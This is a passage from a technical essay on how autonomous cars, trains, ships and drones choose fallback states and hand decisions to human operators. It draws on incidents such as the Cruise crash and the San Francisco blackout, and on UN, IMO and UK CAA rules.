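- everyone the car was tracking nearby before the impact is still in view and clear of it;
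- a separate sensor confirms that nothing is under the car or caught on it;
- the car's estimate of its own position is consistent across its sensors;
- a remote operator has seen the scene and agreed to the movement.

The separate sensor matters because, as Hanselaar and colleagues explain, a planned path is safe only with respect to the objects the system has observed. If Cruise's software had checked the pullover against its own model of the surroundings, the pullover would probably have passed, since the model did not include the woman. A rule can also treat a disappearance as evidence. If a pedestrian was directly ahead, the car detected an impact and the pedestrian then vanished from its data, the safest assumption is that she is under the car. Uber's test car in Tempe had also discarded information it needed about a pedestrian.

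Waiting would have done little harm in San Francisco. Remote staff in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of the impact, by which time the car was pulling over. They had video of the woman on the bonnet and could hear the bumps. If the car had stayed still for 10 seconds, someone could probably have told it not to move. In the motorway example, stopping in the lane carries a risk of 0.1% per minute, so a 10-second check would add a risk of less than 0.02%.

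A car that stays put after every bump can cause harm in other ways. Cruise's cars had already obstructed traffic and emergency crews, so the company had good reason to want them off the road quickly. A car on a level crossing with a train approaching should not wait for permission to move. The rule therefore needs an exception for when staying is clearly more dangerous than moving, and that exception needs its own trigger and evidence, because a general preference for clearing the lane isn't enough to justify moving.

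### What the UN rules prescribe

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. It gives emergency manoeuvres priority. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary and may swerve within its lane. The manoeuvre continues until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. The regulation counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

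When no collision is imminent but the system is reaching its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and stops the car. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. The driver can normally override the system at any point, but the system may weaken or block input that would cause an imminent collision. Later amendments allow lane changes during the manoeuvre, so the car doesn't always have to stop in traffic. The UN vehicle forum had further changes to the regulation on its agenda for June 2026, according to the Council of the EU, so designers should check the latest text.

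This order works because a driver is present and the road is simple. A driverless taxi in a city has no driver to ask, and it may need to stop in many more kinds of places. A wider regulation meant to cover such vehicles is not yet in force. The forum approved it on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so the earliest likely adoption date is the end of January 2027.

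The new regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because it doesn't claim the risk is minimal. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot, and leaving the motorway before stopping.

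This flexibility is sensible, since a fixed order of stopping places would be wrong for some triggers. The manufacturer must justify its choices in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The weak point is the reporting rules. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE warned in a paper listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the draft required reports when a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with others on the way. A crash like Cruise's would presumably have to be reported as a collision, but a car that repeatedly stopped just beyond a blind bend might not appear in the reports until there was a collision.

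### A fire in a railway tunnel

A passenger who sees smoke on a train may pull the emergency handle, expecting the train to stop. In a tunnel, stopping can trap everyone aboard in the smoke, far from an exit. If the train continues to a station or into the open air, passengers can get out and firefighters can reach the fire.

Two fires in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long, show that stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. In December 1969, the crew of a burning train drove it out of the tunnel, where firefighters put out the fire, and nobody died. Japanese National Railways disciplined the crew because its rules required them to stop immediately. On 6 November 1972, fire broke out in the dining car of another train. This crew obeyed the rule and stopped, then tried to uncouple the burning car, but the power failed and the train was stuck. Thirty people died and more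 than 700 were injured. The railway then tested burning carriages on moving trains and changed its rule so that crews keep going until they are out of a tunnel.

The crew stopped the train in 1972, but a passenger pulling a handle that applied the brakes directly would have had the same effect. EU rules for new passenger trains therefore let the driver override the handle. When a passenger pulls it between stations, the train brakes automatically unless the driver acknowledges the alarm within about 10 seconds. The driver can also cancel that braking at any time. If the train is standing at a platform or just leaving one, the handle applies the brakes immediately, because a door may have trapped someone and the platform is a good place to evacuate.

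The same trigger leads to opposite fallback states depending on where the train is. A driverless train has nobody to acknowledge the alarm, so its software has to choose the fallback state based on the train's position. If that position is wrong, the software could stop the train in a tunnel.

A train also has to be able to keep moving with a fire on board. EU rules require trains for the longest tunnels to run for 15 minutes at 80 km/h, which takes them 20 km, and trains for tunnels of up to 5 km to run for 4 minutes. A designer who chooses "continue" as a fallback state has to protect the power, brakes and controls needed to keep moving, just as the car in the earlier example has to save enough power to brake.

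A second trigger can still change which fallback state is safest. In November 1996, a shuttle train carrying lorries caught fire in the Channel Tunnel. One safety rule required the driver to keep going and take the train out of the tunnel, but a warning light in the cab suggested that loose equipment could derail it, and another rule required him to stop. He stopped inside the tunnel. Everyone aboard escaped through the service tunnel, although several suffered from the smoke. Without that escape route, stopping would have been more dangerous, and many people would probably not have survived it in the Hokuriku Tunnel.

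### Ships that cannot simply stop

After its engine stops, a ship can coast for a long way and then drift with the wind and current. To stay in one place, it needs either an anchor or enough power to hold its position, but anchoring in a shipping lane makes it an obstacle.

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship loses propulsion 1 nautical mile from a rocky shore and drifts towards it at 2 knots. It will reach the rocks in 30 minutes. If the water is too deep to anchor until the ship is 0.3 nautical miles from the shore, it has to drift for 21 minutes first, which leaves only 9 minutes if the anchor drags. A remote crew that needs 40 minutes to restart the engine can't save the ship without the anchor or a tug. Ten nautical miles from the shore, the same crew could let the ship drift and restart the engine well before it was in danger.

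Classification societies, private bodies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them, have therefore asked designers for a set of fallback states. Guidance from the Norwegian society DNV for autonomous and remotely operated ships includes a last resort for when the preferred states are no longer possible. A designer might rank continuing at reduced speed first, then holding position, anchoring and drifting. The ranking has to change along the route, because drifting may be acceptable in open water, where anchoring is impossible, but the worst choice near a shore.

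The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, which appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines an operational envelope, the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely. If one function fails but the ship can stay within this envelope, the ship is only in a degraded state and may continue. If it leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designer has defined in advance and notify its crew or remote operators. If the fallback state fails too, contingency plans apply.

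Under the code, designers should assess the risk of each fallback state and show that it won't make the situation worse. The code doesn't rank the states. Depending on that assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available throughout normal operation. Designers can easily overestimate independence. For example, a blackout rules out both holding position and lowering an anchor if the anchor's release depends on the ship's main electrical supply. Designers can look for such shared resources in the same way as they look for common causes of coinciding triggers.

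Autonomous ships also get no privileges over conventional ships under the code, so a designer can't assume that other vessels will keep clear of one just because it has entered a fallback state. If it stops in a busy strait, its fallback state has to include lights, signals and radio messages so that other crews know what it is doing.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that it is not mandatory, and gCaptain reports that it currently applies to cargo ships. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*. Experience with the voluntary code could show whether designers need a standard ranking. For now, leaving the ranking to each ship's risk assessment seems right, because a ferry crossing a harbour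 and a bulk carrier in mid-ocean share so few options.

### A decision table

The designer can put these choices into a table before the machine runs. Each row starts with the trigger, which often determines which movements the machine can still make reliably. If two fallback states are possible, the table first lists the one with less total danger from moving into it and waiting there.

| Trigger | Ability to move | Danger at the stopping place | Chosen state |
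|---|---|---|---|
| Car loses one of several overlapping sensors | Good at low speed | Fast traffic and no hard shoulder | Continue slowly to a refuge |
| Car's main power fails | Good until the backup runs out | Fast traffic | Pull over if there is time, otherwise stop in lane |
| Car's steering is unreliable | Brakes only | Fast traffic | Stop in place and warn other drivers |
| Car hits someone and loses track of them | Good, but moving could kill | A person may be under the car | Stay still until a check shows that moving is safe |
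| Train catches fire in a tunnel | Good for a limited time | Smoke and few exits | Continue to a station or the open air |
| Passenger pulls the handle as a train leaves a platform | Good | Low | Stop immediately |
| Ship loses its remote link in open water | Good | Low | Slow down or hold position |
| Ship loses propulsion near a shore | Drifting only | Rocks | Anchor as soon as the depth allows and call a tug |

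Two rows can apply at once, so the designer has to add a combined row for any pair that requires different states. If a car's main power fails after it has hit someone, it should pull over under the second row but stay where it is under the fourth. The combined row should keep the car still, because people can warn approaching traffic but can't undo a second injury to the person underneath. If the cabin is also on fire, the car should still stay where it is, unlock its doors and tell the passengers to get out.

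## Handing the decision to a human operator

A designer should hand a conflict between safety functions to a person only if that person has time to change the outcome. A car that has hit someone can stay still while a remote operator looks at the scene and decides whether it should move, but a drone two seconds from hitting an aircraft can't wait for an operator.

### The time-budget test

A remote operator's response has five steps, and together they must take less time than the machine has before the harm occurs:

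link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + manoeuvring < time to harm.

Link delay is the time the alert takes to reach the operator plus the time the command takes to reach the machine. Understanding is the time the operator needs to work out which safety functions are active and why, and manoeuvring is the time the machine needs to carry out the decision.

The table applies the test to two conflicts. In one, a drone has 2 seconds to avoid hitting an aircraft. In the other, the drone's battery will be empty in 5 minutes. The low-battery landing function has chosen a playing field, but the function that stops the drone from landing near people can't confirm that the field is empty. The only other landing site is a quarry beyond a busy road. The times are illustrative and assume a slow but competent operator.

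| Step | Aircraft | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Link delay, both ways | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Noticing | 1 s | 10 s |
| Understanding | 2 s | 40 s |
| Deciding | 1 s | 20 s |
| Manoeuvring | 1.5 s | 120 s |
| Total | 6 s | 190.5 s |
| Time to harm | 2 s | 300 s |

The aircraft conflict fails the test because the link and the manoeuvre alone use up the 2 seconds. Better training or a clearer display wouldn't help, so the designer has to settle this conflict in software. The battery conflict passes with almost 110 seconds to spare.

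The designer also has to reserve time for the machine to act if nobody answers. If the drone would then fly to the quarry, which takes 120 seconds, the operator has at most 180 seconds to respond, minus a margin for wind.

Link delay is usually a small part of the total. The driverless taxi company Waymo told a US senator that its delay was about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad, according to The Verge. But designers should use the delay in the conditions that cause the handover, because the normal figure may not apply if, for example, a failing power supply triggers the alert and also weakens the radio.

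### What a handover rule has to state

A rule that only tells the machine to "alert the operator" leaves most of the handover undefined. The designer has to specify:

- which decision passes to a person;
- who receives it;
- when the answer is due;
- what the machine does while it waits;
- what it does if nobody answers;
- whose input prevails if the person and the software both act;
- how control returns.

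Here is a complete rule for the battery conflict.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Decision | Land on the playing field or in the quarry |
| Recipient | The drone's assigned operator, joined by the shift supervisor if the operator hasn't acknowledged the alert within 15 seconds |
| Deadline | 90 seconds after the alert |
| While waiting | Hover within reach of both sites, with aircraft and terrain avoidance active |
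| No answer | Fly to the quarry and land |
| Both act | The operator's choice of site prevails until the drone starts to cross the road; aircraft and terrain avoidance can interrupt either choice |
| Return of control | The software flies the landing after the operator confirms the site on the display; the motors then stay locked until the operator releases them |

The slow operator in the example needs 70.5 seconds to answer, almost 20 seconds less than the deadline allows. An equally slow supervisor who joins after 15 seconds would also answer in time. If neither answers in time, the drone still has 210 seconds of energy for a 120-second flight.

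An autonomous system may hand different decisions to different people. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo's remote assistants give its cars advice but don't drive them. Only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

The system also has to decide what to do while it waits for the operator. A drone can hover and keep both landing sites available, but a car that waits in the middle of a junction blocks traffic.

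### How quickly and how well people take over

Most of the evidence on takeovers comes from drivers in simulators, who sit in the car and have no communication delay. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies with a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover time runs from the request until the driver clearly steers or brakes. In one experiment, drivers had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds, but that doesn't show they understood the traffic around them.

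An average is the wrong basis for a deadline because many people are slower than average. Suppose individual drivers' times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with the meta-analysis's mean of 2.72 seconds and standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. A deadline set at the mean would be too short for about 40% of drivers. One driver in 100 would need more than 7.7 seconds, and one in 1,000 more than 11. Individual times probably vary more than this, because the 129 studies supplied only 520 values, which suggests that most of the values are group averages, and averages vary less than individual times.

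The designer should therefore start from the share of late answers the fallback can safely handle. If a fleet makes 1,000 handovers a month and sets the deadline at 7.7 seconds, about 10 will trigger the fallback. That is acceptable for a car that can pull over, but not for one whose only fallback is to stop on a level crossing.

The meta-analysis also linked longer takeover times to using handheld devices, being inexperienced with takeovers and having more time available. Drivers who respond in 3 seconds in an urgent experiment may take longer when they have 30, so a designer can't count the other 27 seconds as a safety margin.

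The UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives the driver much more time than the average. According to Karakaya, the car must intensify its warning within 4 seconds and normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop on its own. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It must therefore detect the problem more than half a kilometre ahead, or it will have to act before the driver has had the full 10 seconds.

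Drivers can take over quickly and still do it badly. Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021), in *What Just Happened?*, pointed out that nobody knew whether drivers would try to intervene while a car was stopping itself. Karakaya tested this with 56 people in a driving simulator. On a motorway, the car began to stop by itself, once in its lane and once on the hard shoulder. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers intervened during one of the stops, on average 6 seconds after it began. Most of them tried to pass an obstacle on the left, some failed to notice traffic coming from behind, and four crashed. The simulated automation made no errors, so drivers who did nothing stopped safely.

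For half the study, Karakaya disconnected the brake and accelerator pedals during the stop and made the steering wheel harder to turn. This had no significant effect on whether people intervened, and the group with blocked pedals had more dangerous events. Partial blocking seems to be a poor compromise, because drivers still try to override the car but have fewer controls to do it with. Karakaya concludes that a block would have to include the steering, which requires a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres.

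In an earlier survey of 49 people, Karakaya found that they preferred a lane change to a stop. Drivers probably intervened because they had the same preference and disagreed with the car's plan. An operator who can see what the machine is about to do, and why the alternative is dangerous, has less reason to override it.

Remote pilots face the same problem with less information. Bleakley and Sunil's *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities* describes simulated flights of a large unmanned aircraft near Rotterdam. The display could warn the remote pilot up to 75 seconds before a predicted loss of safe separation. But when an airliner descended unexpectedly, the first alert came only 18 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot turned left at once, without waiting for permission from air traffic control. A few seconds later, the collision-avoidance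 system TCAS II issued an instruction to monitor vertical speed, but he didn't notice it and kept turning.

The aircraft passed each other safely, partly because the airliner's crew obeyed an instruction to climb. Afterwards the remote pilot asked whether he should have stopped his turn when the second alert arrived, so his procedures hadn't made clear which instruction took priority. This was one run with one experienced pilot, which is too little to estimate a failure rate. He also knew beforehand that a conflict was planned, so a surprised pilot might have done worse.

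In another run, the engineers cut the radio link, so the unmanned aircraft had to respond to an airliner without help from its remote pilot. It followed the TCAS II instruction to descend, then climbed back to its previous height when the conflict was over. Controllers preferred this automatic return because it made another conflict less likely. A handover rule for a remotely piloted aircraft needs a similar automatic default, since the link can fail before or during the operator's decision.

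### When alarms arrive together

The pilot in Rotterdam missed the second of two alerts. Operators of process plants can face hundreds, so the industry has set targets for alarm rates. ISA-18.2, an American standard on alarm management, and EEMUA 191, a British guide, both rate about one alarm every 10 minutes as acceptable for one operator in steady conditions. ISA-18.2 gives about two every 10 minutes as the most an operator can manage. More than 10 in 10 minutes counts as an alarm flood. EEMUA 191 rates more than 100 in the 10 minutes after a major upset as definitely excessive.

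These figures come from experience in plants where operators have minutes to respond. A remote pilot with 18 seconds may be unable to handle even two alarms. The rate also doesn't measure how difficult each alarm is, so a control room can meet the target and still overload its operators with a few hard problems.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise it. A valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up until it overfilled a vessel in the flare system and broke an outlet pipe, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

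In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also found that the displays gave no overview of the process, so even an operator with time to read every alarm might not have seen that liquid was entering one part of the plant and not leaving it.

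A single faulty sensor can also trigger many alerts at once. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the false reading that made MCAS push the nose down also set off several alerts, including the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall. According to Aerospace America, American investigators found that this combination did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately, although the aircraft's safety assessment had assumed it would.

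This finding appears in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). An NTSB official said Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but not with all the alerts that the sensor fault would cause (Air101, 2019). According to Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA had allowed assumptions about pilots' responses without giving clear direction on multiple alerts. The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess the aircraft with all the alerts. It also asked for similar work on most other airliners and for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

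The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 after requiring new software, revised checklists and pilot training on handling several alerts at once. A US law passed the following month barred the FAA from approving an airliner design after a December 2022 deadline unless its alerting system helped crews prioritise their actions. Congress later exempted the remaining versions of the 737 MAX, on the condition that Boeing add another source of data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow and give pilots a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

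The training and the silencing controls directly address the overload that the investigators described. The exemption weakens the reform because it covers the aircraft that prompted the reform. Designers of other machines can apply the NTSB's recommendation without a new law. For each common cause found in the search for conflicts, they can list every alarm it sets off and time operators in a simulator with all those alarms active.

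### How thinning out alarms can hide a danger

*Suppression* hides alarms that the system expects in its current state. For example, if operators have stopped a pump, the system can hide its low-flow alarm. This is dangerous if the expected state is wrong. Someone may have stopped the wrong pump, or the alarm may stay hidden after the pump restarts. Silencing a false stall warning on an airliner carries a similar risk, because the aircraft may later approach a real stall.

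*Grouping* replaces several related alarms with one. If a drone loses a power supply that feeds five sensors, the operator sees "sensor power lost" instead of five messages. But if a sixth sensor fails for another reason and its alarm joins a group the operator has already acknowledged, the display might not draw attention to the new failure.

A *first-cause display* shows which alarm in a sequence came first, to help the operator find the original fault. But an alarm may come first only because its sensor is the fastest. The display can also make a new fault look like a consequence of an old one. At Milford Haven, such a display might have pointed to the disruption after the storm and drawn attention away from the shut valve.

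All three methods are still better than a new alarm every 2.4 seconds. The designer can limit what the methods hide by giving each suppression an end condition, sounding a grouped alarm again whenever the group grows, and showing how many alarms are hidden. Alarms that need an immediate response should bypass all three unless a separate sensor confirms that they are false. Hiding an alarm is a form of inhibit, so it needs the same records.

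### One operator and twenty vehicles

Alarms from several machines can compete for one operator. Suppose an operator serves 20 vehicles, and each needs help about once an hour, for one minute each time. The operator is busy for 20 minutes in every hour. If the requests arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 15 seconds.

Now suppose one event triggers all 20 requests at once. The operator answers the first immediately, but the last waits 19 minutes, and the average wait is 9.5 minutes. The requests still take only 20 minutes of the operator's hour, so a staffing plan based on average workload would miss these delays.

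The company could shorten the queue in several ways.

| Change | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| None | 19 minutes |
| Seven operators instead of one | 2 minutes |
| Each request takes 6 seconds | 1 minute 54 seconds |
| Eighteen vehicles solve the problem themselves | 1 minute |

Hiring six more operators for a rare event is expensive, so it makes sense to try reducing the number of requests first. Vehicles that need a person's help at every dark traffic light will cause a surge of requests in every power cut. The company can also answer once for all the affected vehicles, for example by confirming that the lights in a district are out.

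The order in which operators help vehicles also matters. If vehicles block one another, helping the first car in the queue may achieve nothing until another car moves. After robotaxis blocked other robotaxis in San Francisco, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that remote assistance may treat each car as independent when the problem involves all of them. Operators should also help a car blocking a fire engine before one that has waited longer at the kerb.

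For unmanned aircraft, ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) helps designers analyse how to divide functions between a pilot and an aircraft. The guide assumes one pilot in charge of one aircraft and does not explicitly consider one operator controlling several. A designer who uses it for a fleet has to account for aircraft queuing for the operator's attention by adding the longest wait to the time-budget test.

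### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But sometimes a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some signals were out by noon and that the cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

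By then the city's mayor was texting blocked locations to Waymo's chief executive. At 5.46 p.m., the mayor reported a car blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo says not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

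The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, which fits the remaining 4%. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not cars. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), or about 43 cars per assistant. If 829 cars had sent requests at the same moment and all 70 assistants had spent a minute on each, the last car would have waited 11 minutes. The cars in San Francisco didn't all send requests at once, but the assistants also had to serve other cities.

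In Waymo's description, a car that asked for confirmation waited until an assistant answered. Waiting is sensible when answers take seconds, but the handover rule had a weakness because it apparently set no deadline after which the car would do something else. A car could stop short of the junction, wait 30 seconds, and then pull over or take its turn with extra caution. Pulling over would be the better default when the car is unsure whether the lights are working, because entering a junction against a red light could kill someone.

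Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, not to lost connections. Still, the same event can increase demand for remote help and weaken the connection it depends on, so adding operators can't be the only protection.

Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so they can respond sooner than the 55 minutes it took to suspend service in December. The company can also now mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. SFCTA adds that Waymo created a form of triage for operational problems and increased training for its emergency hotline staff.

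Reducing the requests and spotting the surge early are the right priorities, but Waymo designed its most specific changes for power cuts. In November 2026, it paused service in San Francisco again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a district as blacked out doesn't help a car facing deep water. An alert for any sudden rise in requests, combined with a deadline for every request, would cover events that nobody had listed.

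Outsiders can't easily judge whether the changes are enough. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance that year, but none disclosed how often their assistants intervened, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that rate, outsiders can't calculate the assistants' normal workload, let alone the queue in an emergency.

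Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the same article, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that after the San Francisco blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. San Francisco's mayor asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Koopman's demand would be the most useful for handovers, because a company would have to show how long the last car waits for an operator when the whole fleet needs help at once.

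### Moving the blame

Critics object that a handover mainly moves blame from the company to the operator. The machine handles the easy situations and passes on the hard ones, often with only seconds left to react. If the operator fails, investigators can point to human error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame as a car's front end absorbs the force of a crash. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, although the company had switched off the car's own emergency braking.

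Remote operation can blur responsibility further. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) accuses the industry of postponing the question of accountability for remote assistants. He argues that the issue is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. On that view, if an assistant takes 11 minutes to give a correct answer, the combination has failed even though the assistant has done nothing wrong.

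Some decisions benefit from a person's judgement. If the Cruise car in San Francisco had waited, a remote operator could probably have recognised that a woman was trapped underneath and told it not to move. The drone's operator can look through the camera and see whether children are using the playing field. Removing operators from these decisions to protect them from blame would make the machines more dangerous.

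The objection is therefore correct about handovers that fail the time-budget test. If the operator had 2 seconds and needed 6, the designer assigned an impossible task and should keep the responsibility. The objection is much weaker when the operator had enough time and information, and the authority to act. Designers can check part of this by using ASTM International's guide to assess whether each person's authority matches their responsibilities.

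A company can make the distinction easier to establish by recording when each alert reached the operator, what the display showed, how many other requests were waiting and when the answer was due. It should also treat an unanswered request as a normal event that the fallback has to handle safely, since an operator who is helping another vehicle when the deadline passes hasn't made an error.

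## A worked design: a drone that must avoid an aircraft while held inside its permitted area

The hardest conflict remaining in the delivery drone's matrix is between avoiding an aircraft and staying inside the permitted area. Suppose the drone has a wingspan of 3 metres and cruises on its wings at 20 m/s, 100 metres above the ground. It uses rotors to hover and land. A separate unit ends the flight in an emergency by stopping the motors and locking the control surfaces, so that the drone falls instead of gliding. The UK's rules are a good starting point because they state exactly what the drone must do at its boundary.

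### The duty to end the flight

The CAA's risk-assessment method uses four areas, each surrounding the one before.

- Flight volume: the drone stays here in normal flight.
- Contingency volume: entering it is always an abnormal situation, and the crew or the software must bring the drone back.
- Ground risk buffer: a drone that leaves the contingency volume out of control should come down on this strip of ground.
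- Adjacent area: the operator must not plan flights over this ground, which reaches at least 5 km beyond the contingency volume.

If the drone can't get back to the flight volume, the crew or the software must begin terminating the flight before the drone crosses the outer edge of the contingency volume. This applies whatever else the crew does, with no exception for a nearby aircraft. The CAA counts flight termination as a loss of control, even when it happens inside the volume.

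The CAA's *COR*, an annex on containment, set numerical targets in the version that applied before 1 October 2026. The drone was allowed to leave its volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or less than once in 10,000 at the highest of three levels. An operator could instead show that no probable single failure would take the drone outside its volume, or no probable or remote single failure at the highest level. At every level, a drone that left the volume had to end its flight immediately. The upper two levels also required that no single failure could take it beyond the ground risk buffer.

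A fleet that flies 500,000 hours a year could have almost 500 exits and still meet the lower target. The target limits how often containment may fail, but it doesn't permit the operator to leave the volume, and the duty to end the flight still applies every time.

The CAA's consultation draft, *Proposed Amendments to UK Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2025), proposed replacing the fixed targets with tables that depend on the operation's overall risk. One of its examples allows at most one exit per 100,000 flight hours. The draft left the duty to act before the outer edge unchanged. The CAA adopted new wording in July 2026 through its *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026), and its rulebook dates the change to 1 October. Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA* reports slightly lower requirements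 for operators whose safety measures also work outside the volume. Designers should therefore take their target from the adopted tables.

The CAA adapted its method from one by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The EU's guidance also builds on the JARUS method, so a European operator works with the same kinds of volume but should check the figures. US rules require small drones to give way to other aircraft, so a drone there may also have to turn to avoid one.

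### An avoidance standard without a boundary

A drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight in airspace shared with other aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid function. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023) defines how well this function must work for drones of up to 25 feet in lower-risk airspace. Its measure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (about 152 and 30 metres).

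If the other aircraft broadcasts its position, the function must reduce the chance of a near mid-air collision to at most 18% of what it would be without the function. If the other aircraft has only a transponder or doesn't cooperate at all, the limit is 30%. These limits assume that the equipment works, and the standard has separate limits for equipment failures.

The standard covers avoiding crewed aircraft, but not terrain or restricted airspace, and it does not specify how to integrate avoidance with a geofence. A designer can therefore meet the standard with a system that steers the drone out of its permitted area, and meet the CAA's rules with another that stops the motors partway through that turn. The 2023 edition describes airspace avoidance as future work, so designers should check for a later edition.

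Adding a boundary can also make a compliant avoidance function fail the standard. Suppose the function achieves exactly 18% in tests without a boundary. In service, 10% of encounters happen so close to the edge that the geofence blocks every useful manoeuvre, and the function then gives no protection. The combined figure is

0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 100% = 26.2%,

which is well over the limit. ASTM requires test encounters to represent the airspace where the drone will fly. A sensible reading would include the boundary in those encounters, even though the standard doesn't ask for it.

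### Making room for the turn

The designer can remove much of the conflict by making the contingency volume wide enough for a complete turn. The worst case is a drone that crosses the edge of the flight volume heading straight out. If it takes 2 seconds to respond, it first travels

20 × 2 = 40 metres.

It then turns with a 30-degree bank. The radius of the turn, which is also how much farther out the drone goes, is

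20² / (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 71 metres.

The drone therefore needs about 111 metres. The turn formula comes from the CAA's draft, which assumes a reaction time of 1 second, so the 2 seconds used here is cautious. The draft also adds 7 metres for errors in the drone's position and the map.

The contingency volume must also leave room for the termination unit to act. If the unit takes half a second to check the drone's position and stop the motors, it has to start 10 metres early. Without an extra 10 metres, it could cut the motors during a turn that was about to succeed. The contingency volume should therefore be about 128 metres wide. The table shows how the width changes with the design.

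| Design | Width of contingency volume |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 2-second delay, 30-degree bank | 128 m |
| Delay reduced to half a second | 98 m |
| Bank increased to 45 degrees | 98 m |
| Both changes | 68 m |
| Original delay and bank, but speed reduced to 10 m/s | 50 m |

Slowing down saves the most space because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. A steeper bank also tightens the turn, but it raises the speed at which the wings stall, by about 19% at 45 degrees, so the drone may not be able to use it. A drone that flies on rotors alone could instead brake from 20 m/s to a hover in about 20 metres, by the draft's formula, but hovering may leave it in the aircraft's path.

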